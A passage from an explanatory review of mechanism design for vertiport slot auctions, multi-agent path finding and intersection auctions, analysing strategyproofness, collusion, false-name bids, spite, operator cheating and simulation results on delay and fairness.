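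They prove that the mechanism is strategyproof (they call this incentive-compatible), individually rational and welfare-maximising. The proof relies on a standard result in Nisan's introduction to mechanism design, which is that VCG-type payments still make honesty optimal when the operator maximises a weighted sum of values plus a term that no report can affect. The congestion cost is such a term, because it depends only on where the aircraft are.

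The theorem needs several assumptions:

- An owner's value is the sum of the values of its aircraft's routes. A firm that wants a second air taxi at a vertiport only if the first one gets there cannot express this in its bids.
- Owners care only about their own value and payments.
- The operator finds the allocation with the highest welfare, and not merely a good one. Su and colleagues reformulate the problem to make this easier but leave numerical tests to later work.
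- The set of aircraft and time slots is fixed. The operator would repeat the auction as time passes, but the proof covers one auction at a time, so the guarantee is static.

### What "individually rational" promises

Suppose two owners have equal weights and congestion has no cost. Owner 2's aircraft occupies the only spot at a vertiport. Staying is worth 4 to owner 2, and leaving for a free spot elsewhere is worth 1. Owner 1 values landing at 10 and gets nothing if it cannot land.

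| Allocation | Value to owner 1 | Value to owner 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner 2's aircraft stays | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Owner 2's aircraft leaves and owner 1 lands | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The mechanism moves the aircraft. If owner 1 had bid zero, owner 2 would have kept a value of 4 instead of 1, so owner 1 pays 3. If owner 2 had bid zero, owner 1 would still have landed and received 10, so owner 2 pays nothing. Owner 1 has a net gain of 7. Owner 2 is left with 1, which is 3 less than if its aircraft had stayed.

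The mechanism still counts as individually rational, because Su and colleagues require only that a truthful owner has a utility of at least zero. They prove a slightly stronger condition, that an owner gets at least the value of the routes its aircraft would receive if the owner bid zero for everything. For owner 2, that value is also 1. Neither condition guarantees that an owner does as well as it would by keeping its aircraft parked.

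Owner 2 could keep the spot only by outbidding owner 1, and it would then pay 10 for something worth 4 to it. Even an owner that valued staying at 12 would have to pay 10 to stay. The auction in effect treats an occupied spot as the operator's property. That may suit a public vertiport that rents spots by the hour, but not one where owners have paid for long stays.

If the operator passed owner 1's payment of 3 on to owner 2, it would exactly cover owner 2's loss, but it would also give owner 2 a reason to exaggerate. If owner 2 claimed that staying was worth 10, its aircraft would still move, and it would receive the 9 that owner 1 would then have to pay.

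A VCG rule that respected owner 2's claim to the spot would use the aircraft staying there as its baseline. It would pay owner 2 the full 10 that the aircraft's departure is worth to owner 1, while owner 1 would still pay 3, so the operator would have to cover the remaining 7.

A larger weight would also protect owner 2. With a weight of 4, staying would count for 16 against a total of 14 for moving, and owner 2 would pay 2.5 to keep its spot. This would maximise the operator's weighted welfare but reduce the owners' combined value from 11 to 4.

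Under Su and colleagues' formulas, owner 2 can also profit from a manipulation that the theorem does not cover. The theorem rules out gains from false bids for a given menu of routes, but the owners submit the menus. If owner 2 lists staying parked as its aircraft's only option, no feasible allocation lets owner 1 land, with or without owner 2's bids, so owner 2 pays nothing and keeps a spot worth 4. The operator could add a departure route to every menu, but it would need to know that the aircraft could fly it, and an owner could claim that the battery was flat.

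### Truthful path finding for large numbers of vehicles

In the vertiport auction, owners propose the routes, but in dense airspace the operator may have to find them itself, which is called multi-agent path finding. Each vehicle needs a path through a network of places, and no two vehicles may be in the same place at once or swap places along the same link.

*Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added private information to this task. Each vehicle has a value for reaching its goal and a cost for each time step on the way, and can misreport both. The paper assumes that each vehicle reports its start and goal truthfully, because a path between the wrong places would be useless to it.

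VCG payments would make truthful reporting optimal if the operator could always find the best plan, but finding it quickly becomes infeasible as the number of vehicles grows. Using an approximate method can break the guarantee. Under VCG payments, a vehicle gains whenever the plan's total value rises. If its true report leads the search to a plan with a total value of 6, and a false report leads to one with a true total value of 7, the vehicle gains 1 by lying.

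Friedrich and colleagues avoid this by fixing the set of candidate plans independently of the reports that vehicles can falsify. The operator then picks the best plan in that set according to the reports. This condition is called maximal-in-range. The set may leave out the best plan of all, but no lie can add a plan to it, so the usual VCG proof applies to the smaller set. They propose three mechanisms:

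- Payment-CBS uses conflict-based search, which starts with the shortest path for each vehicle. When two paths collide, the search tries two alternatives, barring one vehicle or the other from that place at that time. It continues until it finds the best collision-free plan.
- Exhaustive-PBS resolves each collision by giving one of the two vehicles priority, and the other plans around it. It explores both choices at every collision and picks the best of all the resulting plans.
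- Monte Carlo prioritized planning, or MCPP, draws a number of complete priority orders at random. For each order, it plans one vehicle at a time, with each avoiding the paths of those before it, and it then picks the best of the resulting plans.

Calculating payments requires extra searches in the first mechanism. To charge a vehicle for the loss it causes, the operator must know the best plan for the other vehicles if that vehicle were absent. Conflict-based search finds only the best plan with every vehicle present, so the operator has to run it again without that vehicle. With 100 vehicles, this means 101 searches, and the time each one takes may grow exponentially with the number of vehicles. The searches can run in parallel if the operator has enough processors.

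The other two mechanisms need no extra searches because they have already calculated every plan in their set. To find the comparison plan for a vehicle, the operator sets that vehicle's value and cost to zero, leaves its path in place and picks the best plan in the set. This method resembles the pseudo-bids in the vertiport auction. It preserves truthfulness because the vehicle's own report affects neither the set nor the comparison plan.

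Friedrich and colleagues tested the mechanisms on four standard maps, with 100 random cases for each setting and time limits of 60 or 90 minutes. Payment-CBS produced the highest welfare but could not finish the larger cases in time, and exhaustive-PBS scaled about as poorly. MCPP with 100 random orders handled far more vehicles, including 1,810 in one test, and achieved higher welfare than a single random order. Drawing more orders raised both welfare and computing time.

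The welfare gain depends on traffic and on how much the vehicles' costs differ. On a three-dimensional map of Paris, even the optimal plan was only slightly better than a single random order, because the vehicles had plenty of room to avoid each other.

Their baseline, which they label first-come, first-served, uses a single random order. It is strategyproof because it ignores what vehicles report about their values and costs. But a random draw removes the race to book early, so the comparison leaves out the hoarding that Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks describe. Real first-come, first-served reservations could perform worse than this baseline.

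Most payments in the test with 1,810 vehicles were zero or very small. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the vehicles hinder each other little. The payments could also be small because the payment rule leaves each vehicle's path in place and so never charges for space that the vehicle occupies in every candidate plan.

The proof treats each vehicle as a separate principal, so it does not cover a fleet owner who understates one vehicle's cost to reduce another's bill. For exhaustive-PBS and MCPP, the operator can fix this with little extra computation by setting the values and costs of all of an owner's vehicles to zero at once and using the plans it has already calculated. Payment-CBS would need one extra search per owner instead of one per vehicle.

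### Later designs

*Where Paths Collide*, a 2025 survey of multi-agent path finding, still lists designing mechanisms to deter misreporting as a promising research direction. Later work shows that an added feature or a shortcut can easily undo a mechanism's truthfulness guarantee.

*Paying for Space* (Chakrabarti and Dixit, 2026) gives each aircraft its own corridor of airspace, within which it plans its own flight. The ideal version of the mechanism uses exact VCG payments but is too difficult to compute. The practical version first plans collision-free paths from the reported preferences and then draws corridor boundaries between those paths. Reports therefore affect which corridors are available, which violates the maximal-in-range condition. Chakrabarti and Dixit acknowledge that the truthfulness guarantee does not carry over and call the mechanism "incentive-aware rather than strategyproof."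 They compare truthful and false reports in simulations.

Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, extend Friedrich and colleagues' work because its plans can leave some vehicles much better off than others. They keep only plans that pass three fairness tests and state without proof that their mechanism is strategyproof. The tests use reported costs, so a vehicle that misreports its costs can change which plans pass.

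Their payment rule also rewards lying when the set of plans is fixed. A vehicle pays a critical value, which depends on the others' reports, for each step in its path. Suppose two plans pass the tests, and a different vehicle waits in each. The vehicle that waits takes 3 steps and the other takes 2. The rival reports a cost of 2 a step, so the critical value is 2. If a vehicle with a true cost of 1 a step reports honestly, it takes 3 steps and bears a cost of 3 plus a payment of 6, for a total of 9. If it claims a cost of 3 a step, it takes 2 steps and bears a cost of 2 plus a payment of 4, for a total of 6.

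Other papers do not try to prove truthfulness. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (Im, Fotiadis et al., 2025) proves that self-interested participants reach agreement within a bounded number of steps without disclosing their valuations. *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding* (Riehl, Schlapbach et al., 2026) uses karma to share detours more evenly among cooperative warehouse robots. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (Wu, Weitz et al., 2025) replaces bids with route tolls and landing fees set by a regulator, and assumes the owners' costs are known.

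Several of the vertiport auction's designers also moved away from direct reports of value. In *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility* (2024), Maheshwari, Mendoza and colleagues object that truthful bids expose sensitive business information. In their design, the operator gives each aircraft "air credits", usable only within the system, and announces prices for each region and time. The aircraft respond with the routes they want, and the operator adjusts the prices until demand roughly fits capacity. Unused credits carry over to later auctions.

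Maheshwari and colleagues tested this mechanism on 177 simulated drone deliveries over Toulouse, with half the capacity needed to serve every request. It left 35 flights without a slot, compared with 43 and 70 under two versions of a conventional auction with rising prices. These results assume that every aircraft follows the bidding program honestly. An owner with many aircraft could try to hold prices down by having some of them understate their demand. The researchers suggest that a proxy program could bid for each aircraft, but they leave open how to audit whether participants act honestly.

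## Theory of collusion, false identities, spite and cheating by the operator

A strategyproof mechanism removes a vehicle's incentive to lie on its own by basing the price of its place on the other vehicles' reports. But each vehicle's report then helps determine what the others pay, so a lie that gains the liar nothing can still be worth money to someone else.

### A bribe at the junction

Vehicles A, B and C, with delay costs of 10, 6 and 3 cents a second, cross in that order. A pays 9 cents, the sum of the costs reported by the vehicles behind it, and B pays 3. If B reports 3.1 cents instead of 6, it still crosses second and still pays 3 cents, but A pays only 6.1. If A then gives B half the saving, each gains about 1.5 cents at the operator's expense, and no vehicle waits longer.

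Collusion can also change the crossing order. If B reported zero, it would cross last and pay nothing. A's bill would fall to 3 cents, but B would wait another second. With these delay costs, the pair would do about as well as if B reported just above 3 cents. If B's true delay cost were 5 cents, the pair would do better with B last, bearing 13 cents between them, compared with 14 if B reported just above 3 and 16 if both were honest. C would then cross ahead of B despite having a lower delay cost, so the collusion would raise the total cost of delay as well as reduce the operator's revenue.

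An owner of both A and B needs no bribe. The table shows the owner's combined costs in cents, again with B's true delay cost at 6.

| The operator charges | B's report | Order | Payments | Cost of waiting | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per vehicle | 6 (true) | A, B, C | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Per vehicle | Just above 3 | A, B, C | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Per vehicle | 0 | A, C, B | 3 | 12 | 15 |
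| Per owner | 6 (true) | A, B, C | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the operator charges per owner, the owner pays only the 6 cents that C loses by waiting two seconds. The owner then has no reason to lower B's report, because a report just above 3 leaves the bill at 6 cents and a report of zero raises the owner's total cost from 12 to 15 cents.

Under the same rule, separate owners can gain by posing as one. If A and B belong to different firms but register as a single owner, their joint bill falls from 12 cents to 6. They save twice as much as they could by shading, and neither has to misstate its delay cost. If C joins them, nobody pays anything. Ownership checks can catch these false registrations, but not private agreements between separate firms.

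### Why no payment rule stops every coalition

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, modelled a group that decides whether to carry out a public project after each member states what the project is worth to it. They showed that no rule can always reach the efficient decision, be strategyproof for individuals and also resist coalitions of a fixed size, whatever that size is.

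In one example, three people value a project at −3, +1 and +1. If they report honestly, the total is negative and the project fails. If the two supporters each claim +3, the project goes ahead and neither pays a VCG charge, because either claim alone offsets the opponent's −3. The supporters risk a loss, though, because if the opponent reports −5, each of them has to pay 2 for a project they value at 1.

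Green and Laffont also found two cases in which coalitions do less harm. In the first, the operator knows who belongs to which coalition, so it can treat each coalition as one participant, and truthful reporting is optimal again. Owner-level charging is an example of this. The second case is a large population. When values follow a normal distribution, the chance that any coalition much smaller than the square root of the population size can gain a noticeable amount per member falls towards zero as the population grows. That might help with an airspace price that thousands of drones share, but it offers little protection at a junction with four vehicles.

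In the simplest conspiracy, one participant pays another to misreport and nobody else lies. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, calls a rule bribe-proof if it is strategyproof and no such payment can leave both parties better off. Schummer proves that if there are finitely many outcomes and each participant's possible values form a connected range, then under any bribe-proof rule, efficient or not, one participant's report never affects another's net benefit.

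The three vehicles meet these conditions because there are six possible orders and a delay cost can be any number in a range. A bribe-proof rule would have to leave A equally well off whatever B reported. A fixed order does this by ignoring the reports, but an auction is meant to use them.

Some bribe-proof rules do respond to reports. In one of Schummer's examples, an office worker may run a noisy air conditioner if they pay the neighbour 1, which is exactly the harm the noise does. The rule works because everyone knows the size of the harm. A junction operator holds the auction because it doesn't know how much a second of delay harms B.

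The theorem describes a worst case, because it assumes that the briber pays and the other party lies as promised. It still holds if part of the bribe is lost in the transfer. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* reaches a similarly negative conclusion for bidders who do not know each other's values: no efficient and strategyproof auction resists even very simple bribes. These bribes are fairly easy to enforce, since a briber can often check whether a rival took part and no money has to change hands after the auction.

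### Paying bidders to admit that they collude

An operator that cannot prevent coalitions can try to learn about them. An auction designed by Chen and Micali requires each firm to report both its cost and its partners. If two firms' statements about each other conflict, the operator awards no contract and imposes penalties. Otherwise the lowest bidder wins the contract and is paid the lowest bid from outside its coalition. A coalition therefore gains nothing by hiding, but it keeps a profit that its members would not have made if they had competed.

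In *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, Aryal and Gabrielli (2015) estimated this profit from California highway contracts awarded between 2002 and 2008. Statistical tests flagged 15 of 413 bidders as possible colluders. The new auction would have cost the state about $34 million more (1.6% of construction spending) if four of them formed a ring, and about $107 million more (5%) if all 15 did. Aryal and Gabrielli point out that this extra cost should be compared with the losses from undetected collusion, which nobody can measure. The state would also have to promise not to use the declarations in prosecutions.

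At the junction, the corresponding rule would let A and B declare their pact and pay 6 cents. The operator would lose more revenue than it does when B shades its report, but the vehicles would always cross in the efficient order.

### False names and vehicles that need the whole junction

The colluders so far have included a vehicle that was going first anyway, but under VCG payments, bidders who should lose can also win by colluding. Suppose a turning truck's path conflicts with the paths of two cars, which do not conflict with each other. Going now is worth 20 cents to the truck and 5 cents to each car. If everyone bids honestly, the truck goes and pays 10 cents.

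If each car instead bids 20 cents, both cars go and pay nothing. If either car were absent, the other's bid would still match the truck's, so neither car on its own appears to make anyone worse off. Together the cars gain 10 cents, while the truck loses a crossing worth 20 cents. This example adapts one by Ausubel and Milgrom, in which two bidders get a pair of radio licences for nothing. Each licence is worth $0.5 billion to them, while a rival would pay $2 billion for the pair.

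The two cars have to trust each other. If one bids 20 cents and the other bids its true value of 5, both still win, but the first car pays 15 cents for a crossing worth 5. A single owner of both cars doesn't face this risk. If the operator knew that the cars had one owner, it would charge 20 cents for two crossings worth 10, and the owner would lose money by lying. But if the owner registers each car under a different name, it gets both crossings free.

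An operator thus has to guard against two owners who gain by posing as one, as in the queue, and against one owner who gains by posing as two, as here. The same distortion discourages genuine mergers. Ausubel and Milgrom describe two firms that each value a licence at $2 billion and face the same rival. They pay nothing as separate bidders but would pay $2 billion after a merger, so they will merge only if that makes the licences worth at least $2 billion more to them.

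Ausubel and Milgrom prove that neither false names nor collusion among losing bidders is profitable if every bidder sees the goods as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never makes a bidder want less of another. If even one bidder might not see them this way, the other bidders can have values that make both strategies profitable. The proof assumes that the possible bidders include some who value each bundle at the sum of the values of its goods.

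This condition seems likely to fail often in traffic, because a vehicle can't use half a path through a junction, or an air taxi a take-off slot without a place to land. Even where the condition holds, it doesn't protect the operator from A's bribe to B, because it works only against coalitions made up entirely of losers.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, showed that no auction for bundles can both guarantee that goods go to the bidders who value them most and make false names unprofitable in every case. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), by the same researchers, presents a protocol that uses reserve prices to decide whether to sell goods together or separately. It makes truthful bidding under a single name optimal, but the allocation may not be efficient. In simulations, it still created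 more value than always selling everything as one bundle.

A reserve price could also protect the truck. If each car had to pay at least 6 cents to go now, two cars that each valued going now at 5 cents would lose money by winning. But the reserve would also delay an honest car with the same value when no truck was waiting. The operator has to let such a car cross eventually, so it could apply the reserve only to early crossings. A reserve also limits how far bribes can lower the price, though the operator needs a rough idea of typical delay costs to set it.

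Verifying identities is a direct defence against false names. It is easier at a junction, where a camera can count the cars, than in an airspace system that accepts bookings for aircraft still on the ground. It also gives the operator a record of each owner's movements, which some owners would want to keep private.

### Payments that a rival could not improve on

Another defence keeps the auction and changes the payments. An outcome is in the core if no group of bidders could strike a separate deal with the operator that would leave all of them, including the operator, better off. When the two cars cross for free, the truck and the operator could strike such a deal, because the truck would pay something. A core-selecting rule therefore makes the cars pay at least 20 cents between them, so they would lose 10 cents by lying.

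Karaca, Sessa and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods*, tested this idea on a small electricity network with three generators. The operator here is a buyer, so collusion raises the price instead of lowering it. With honest bids and VCG payments, generator 3 supplies all 20 megawatt-hours. It spends $140 to produce the power and receives $260.

Generators 1 and 2 each spend $130 to produce 10 megawatt-hours, and they would lose if they bid honestly. If both offer their power for nothing, they win, and the VCG rule pays each of them $140, the amount the operator would have had to spend without that generator. Together they make a $20 profit, and the buyer's cost rises from $260 to $280. The waste is larger than the price increase, because generator 3 could have produced the same power for $140 instead of $260.

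Under core-selecting payments, generator 3's offer of $140 caps what the other two can receive together. Each gets $70, and the pair loses $120. When everyone is honest, generator 3 still receives $260. Karaca and colleagues prove that no group of losing bidders can profit by colluding under such a rule. A bidder using several false names can earn no more than it would by bidding honestly under VCG payments. They add that no payment rule can stop the bidders from all inflating their bids together.

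Unlike VCG, the rule is not strategyproof. Suppose going now is worth 20 cents to each car, and the operator uses the version that Karaca and colleagues favour, which takes the core payments that are best for the bidders overall and picks those closest to VCG. If both cars report truthfully, they outbid the truck and pay 10 cents each. If one reports only 12 cents, it pays 6 and the other pays 14. Each car therefore has an incentive to underreport and let the other pay more, as cars in the same lane did in Carlino's auction. If both report 9 cents, the truck goes instead.

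The payments are also harder to calculate, because the operator has to consider every group of winners that a rival offer might displace. Karaca and colleagues used bids from a weekly Swiss auction for reserve power, which had 28 winners. Checking every group would have taken 68 years. A method that adds only the necessary constraints took 11 minutes, barely longer than the VCG calculation. That is fast enough for a weekly auction but not for a junction, where the operator has about a second to calculate payments.

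Electricity markets often can't rely on plain VCG payments to prevent collusion, because the limits of a power network generally violate the known conditions under which VCG resists it (*Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets*, 2018). According to *On the theory and applications of mechanism design and coalitional games* (2020), the price that many markets already set for each location is core-selecting. A large generator can still raise that price by overbidding or withholding capacity.

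Bidding in rounds is another way to reach the core. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) describes an auction in which bidders name their own bundles. The auction ends in the core if they bid straightforwardly, but straightforward bidding is a stable strategy only when the goods are substitutes.

### Spite

A spiteful owner can act alone, since B can raise A's bill by overstating its own delay cost. Under a strategyproof rule, B neither gains nor loses by doing this as long as it stays behind A, so if B knows A's report, even slight ill will is enough reason to overstate.

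Spite is risky for B if it has to guess A's delay cost. Suppose B thinks that cost is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 15 cents, C reports 3 cents, and B values each cent A loses at a quarter of a cent. If B raises its report slightly, it adds to A's bill whenever A still goes first, but it may overtake A and pay more than the extra second is worth. These effects balance when B reports 7.8 cents instead of its true delay cost of 6. If A's delay cost is between 6 and 7.8 cents, B then goes first even though delay costs A more.

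Owners who compete over many flights may harm a rival as a business strategy. Seuken and colleagues give the example of a drone operator that flies costly detours to fill a piece of airspace and keep a competitor out. They warn that such behaviour could discourage competition and lead to a monopoly. Fleets can also harm others by choosing their routes together, even if all their bids are truthful.

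Keeping reports secret makes spite riskier, as B's guess shows. If winners paid their own bids, B's report would no longer set A's price, and B could hurt A only by taking the slot and paying for it. But owners would then have a reason to underbid. Charging for reserved airspace makes blocking more expensive, although an owner already willing to take a detour may also be willing to pay the charge.

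### An operator who invents a runner-up

An operator that keeps the revenue has a reason to lie. It could tell A that B and C each reported 9.9 cents, and tell B that C reported 5.9. A would pay 19.8 cents and B would pay 5.9, so the operator would collect 25.7 cents instead of 12. Each vehicle would find what it was told plausible, and the vehicles would discover the fraud only by comparing what the operator had told them.

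Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auctioneer's departure from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened under honest play. An auction is credible if the auctioneer never gains from a safe departure. A second-price auction isn't credible, because a bidder who offers $100 and is charged $99 can't tell whether anyone else bid $99. One auctioneer in Connecticut admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bids, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

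"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" proves that an auction can have at most two of three properties: static (each bidder bids once, without seeing other bids), strategyproof and credible. The proof covers single-item auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue, where bidders have independent private values and only the winner pays.

- A first-price auction with a reserve is static and credible. The winner pays its own bid, so an invented runner-up changes nothing, but truthful bidding is no longer optimal.
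- A second-price auction with a reserve is static and strategyproof, but the auctioneer can cheat.
- An ascending auction with a reserve is strategyproof and credible. If the auctioneer invents a bid to push up the price, the real bidder may drop out, and this risk outweighs the expected gain. The cost is time, because bidding takes several rounds.

An ascending auction may take too long for a junction that clears bids every second, but it could be used for vertiport slots sold hours ahead. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible when the seller privately knows its own cost, while an ascending auction can still work. A vertiport operator could be in this position if it alone knew how much it would save by leaving a pad empty.

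Public bids remove the problem that Akbarpour and Li describe, since everyone can check the runner-up's bid. But they also expose business information and help colluders. A can see at once whether B shaded its report as agreed, and software agents that bid every few seconds could punish a defector almost immediately. Akbarpour and Li mention that auction houses may hide the winner's identity to tempt members of a bidding ring to break their agreement.

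Ausubel and Milgrom note that encryption can let bidders verify the result without seeing the bids. This check can show that the operator applied the rule correctly to the bids it recorded, but not that every bid came from a real vehicle. An operator that also controls registration could therefore still submit a runner-up bid under a false name.

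## Simulations and experiments on delay and unequal budgets

Researchers have mostly used simulated traffic, in which every driver bids by a fixed formula, to study how much waiting an auction saves and how much of the remaining delay falls on drivers with little money. Proofs can establish who would gain by lying, but not these amounts.

### One junction and a model of Madrid

Vasirani and Ossowski used a simulated four-way junction to test their auction, in which drivers bid for a whole crossing and winners pay what they bid. Traffic ranged from 29 to 832 vehicles over 30 minutes. Most drivers bid a random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on 100 cents. The researchers also followed a few drivers with set budgets, from 10 cents to $100, who bid their entire budget on the one crossing.

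High bidders typically waited about 30% less than low bidders. Delay fell noticeably as bids rose from $1 to $1.50, but above $10 higher bids made little difference. Even a driver with unlimited money could not buy an immediate crossing. In heavy traffic the manager accepts requests only from cars close to the junction, so a rich driver far back in the queue cannot bid. A driver who wins and then runs late has to bid again, against new rivals.

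Average delay across all drivers was about the same as under first-come, first-served in light traffic and noticeably higher in heavy traffic. The auction maximises the total value of the accepted bids, which can mean letting fewer cars through. For example, if a turning car bids 200 cents and conflicts with three cars that bid 60 cents each, the turning car wins and the other three have to brake, even though they could have crossed together. A single large bid can thus hold up everyone else, just as a single early request can under first-come, first-served. The manager rejected up to four times as many requests under the auction as under first-come, first-served.

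That drawback might be justified if the high bidders were the people who lose most by waiting. The simulation can't test this, because it gives drivers bids but doesn't separately model how much waiting hurts them. Vasirani and Ossowski accept that real drivers might bid less than a slot is worth to them, but argue that this would only reduce the operator's revenue. That is true if everyone underbids in the same proportion. But if a driver who values the slot at 100 cents bids 60, and a rival who values it at 80 bids 70, the slot goes to the driver who values it less.

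They then simulated a simplified version of Madrid's road network in the morning peak, with more than 11,000 vehicles setting off within 50 minutes. Each junction manager set a minimum price for each approach road and raised it as traffic built up. Drivers took the shortest route on which they could afford every minimum price, and bid in an auction at each junction. Average travel time was lower than under first-come, first-served for 30 of the 42 combinations of origin and destination, and on one of the busiest it fell from 57 minutes to 27. Drivers who bid between 150 and 200 cents took 58% longer than they would have with no hold-ups at junctions, while those who bid less than 50 cents took 114% longer.

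The time saving came from prices steering drivers away from busy junctions, not from the auctions, since trips were slightly shorter on average with prices alone than with both. The baseline was also easy to beat, because under first-come, first-served every simulated driver took the shortest route as if the roads were empty. A navigation service that reported queues might have achieved part of the improvement without charging anyone.

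### Four American cities

Carlino and colleagues ran their auctions on street maps of Austin, Baton Rouge, San Francisco and Seattle. Some junctions had stop signs, some had traffic signals and some took reservations. In each run, 30,000 drivers with budgets spread evenly from zero to $5 set off between random points over three hours, and the run ended when all had arrived. The researchers repeated each comparison with three sets of trips.

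They compared several ways of deciding who goes next:

- First in, first out serves requests in order and runs traffic signals in a fixed cycle.
- Equal votes gives every driver one vote, whatever their budget.
- The auction uses the "fair wallet", which spreads each driver's budget over the junctions still ahead.
- Fixed bids has each driver bid the same personal amount at every junction.

They also tried the last three with "system bids", boosts the operator gives to some candidates. The table shows the mean trip time in seconds.

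| City | First in, first out | Equal votes | Auction | Fixed bids | Equal votes + system bids | Auction + system bids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,744 | 4,696 | 4,337 |
| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,652 | 1,240 | 1,236 |
| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,843 | 1,593 | 1,573 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 2,876 | 3,599 | 3,488 |

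Auctions appeared to help most in Seattle, where they cut the mean trip time by 43%, from 4,713 seconds to 2,666, but equal votes alone cut it to 2,926, which is 87% of the improvement. When every driver has one vote, the side with the most cars wins. In 2015, Levin and Boyles likewise traced much of the gain from intersection auctions to longer queues winning more often. A long queue contains more bidders, so its total bid tends to be higher even if nobody in it is in a hurry. An operator could instead count the cars and give priority to the longest queue, without charging anyone.

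In San Francisco, by contrast, equal votes made almost no difference, while the auction saved 287 seconds. Fixed bids saved only 40 seconds, although they also favoured drivers with more money. The auction may have saved more because of when drivers bid high. Carlino and colleagues note that the fair wallet bids more towards the end of a trip, when it has money left over and few junctions to spend it on. It also bids more per junction on short trips. Giving priority to trips that are nearly over takes cars off the road sooner and so lowers the average, just as serving customers with small baskets first can shorten the average wait at a till. If this explanation is right, part of the saving comes from the bidding program and would disappear if drivers bid in another way.

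In Baton Rouge, the plain auction was slower than first in, first out (1,821 seconds against 1,599). System bids cut the auction's time to 1,236 seconds, but equal votes with system bids did about as well, at 1,240. In Seattle, system bids made the auction more than 800 seconds slower. Carlino and colleagues set the strength of the system bids by hand, and they call for more trials before drawing strong conclusions.

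The mean for the Seattle auction was 2,666 seconds when all drivers counted equally and 2,497 when each trip was weighted by the driver's budget, so drivers with more money arrived sooner on average. The weighted mean measures efficiency only if a larger budget means that the driver's time is worth more. That may not be true, since a driver with 50 cents may be late for work while one with $5 is running an errand.

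Neither study can show manipulation, because the drivers never adjust their bidding based on its results. A rule can therefore produce short delays in simulation and still reward lying, as Carlino's payment rule does.

### Drivers who are always outbid

Even if everyone bids honestly, a low bidder's request can "starve" because higher-ranking requests keep arriving ahead of it. Carlino and colleagues give the example of a driver waiting to turn left across a steady stream of drivers with more money. Each round of the auction gives priority to the side that bids more, so the waiting driver may never get across. Rey's mechanism has the same weakness.

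Vasirani and Ossowski believed that their design ruled this out. If the manager rejects a car that has already stopped at the edge of the junction, it then ignores requests from further away, so the stopped car no longer competes with the cars behind it. They say this prevents any driver's bid from failing indefinitely. But the manager keeps a separate distance limit for each lane, so the limit does not seem to stop higher bidders on the crossing roads. On fairness more broadly, they suggest that rich drivers would at least contribute more to road upkeep.

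System bids are a more direct remedy. In the scheme of Carlino and colleagues, the operator multiplies the total bid for a stalled car by the number of seconds it has waited. Suppose a car bids 2 cents against a stream of new arrivals that each bid 40 cents and have not waited. After 21 seconds its bid counts as 42 cents and it wins. The operator divides the price by the same multiplier, so the car never pays more than its own bid, and here it pays 1.9 cents. If the car had bid nothing, the operator would first add 1 cent, and the car would get across after 41 seconds.

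Other boosts are meant to keep traffic flowing smoothly. The operator multiplies a bid by 7 if the car's path is compatible with the paths of cars already accepted, and by 5 if the road the car would enter has room. Drivers trying to leave a full lane get a boost that grows with the number of cars stuck behind them.

A high enough bid can still override any of these boosts, but in every city except Austin, the system bids helped low bidders so much that the auction gave nearly the same results as equal votes. That protects poorer drivers but largely removes the distinction the auction was supposed to make between urgent and less urgent trips. The waiting boost also makes underbidding safer. A rich driver who can spare 20 seconds may bid 2 cents and wait for the multiplier to grow, and the operator can't distinguish this driver from one who has only 2 cents.

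### Paying the vehicles that wait

In 2020, Lin and Jabari proposed that vehicles gaining priority should pay the vehicles that give way. Low bidders would still wait, but they would be paid for it.

The earlier example, in which vehicles A, B and C have delay costs of 10, 6 and 3 cents a second, illustrates the effect of such payments. Under the VCG rule, A pays 9 cents and B pays 3. In the simplest kind of direct payment (not necessarily the one Lin and Jabari use), this money goes to the vehicles that the payer delays. A gives 6 cents to B and 3 to C, and B gives 3 to C. The table shows each vehicle's waiting costs plus its payments, minus any money it receives. In the last column, the operator instead refunds to each vehicle the lower of the other two vehicles' reports.

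| Vehicle | Random order (average) | Operator keeps the money | Direct payments | Refund of the lower other report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10) | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| B (6) | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| C (3) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

With direct payments, every vehicle does better than in a random order. But a vehicle's compensation now depends on the delay cost it claims. If B claims 9.9 cents, it still crosses second, but A has to pay it 9.9 cents instead of 6. B then comes out 0.9 cents ahead instead of losing 3. C can do even better by claiming 5.9 cents, since it stays last and receives 11.8 cents for a wait that costs it 6.

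The refund in the last column avoids this. A vehicle's refund depends only on the other vehicles' reports, so truthful reporting remains the best choice. The three refunds (3, 3 and 6 cents) add up to the 12 cents the operator collects. No vehicle does worse than it would in a random order. The method does not work with only two vehicles, and it assumes that no other vehicles arrive.

The mechanism also remains open to bribery. If B claims 9.9 cents, its own cost stays at 6 cents, but C's refund rises from 6 to 9.9 cents and A pays 9.9 cents instead of 6. C could share the extra 3.9 cents with B in return for the claim.

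### How karma works

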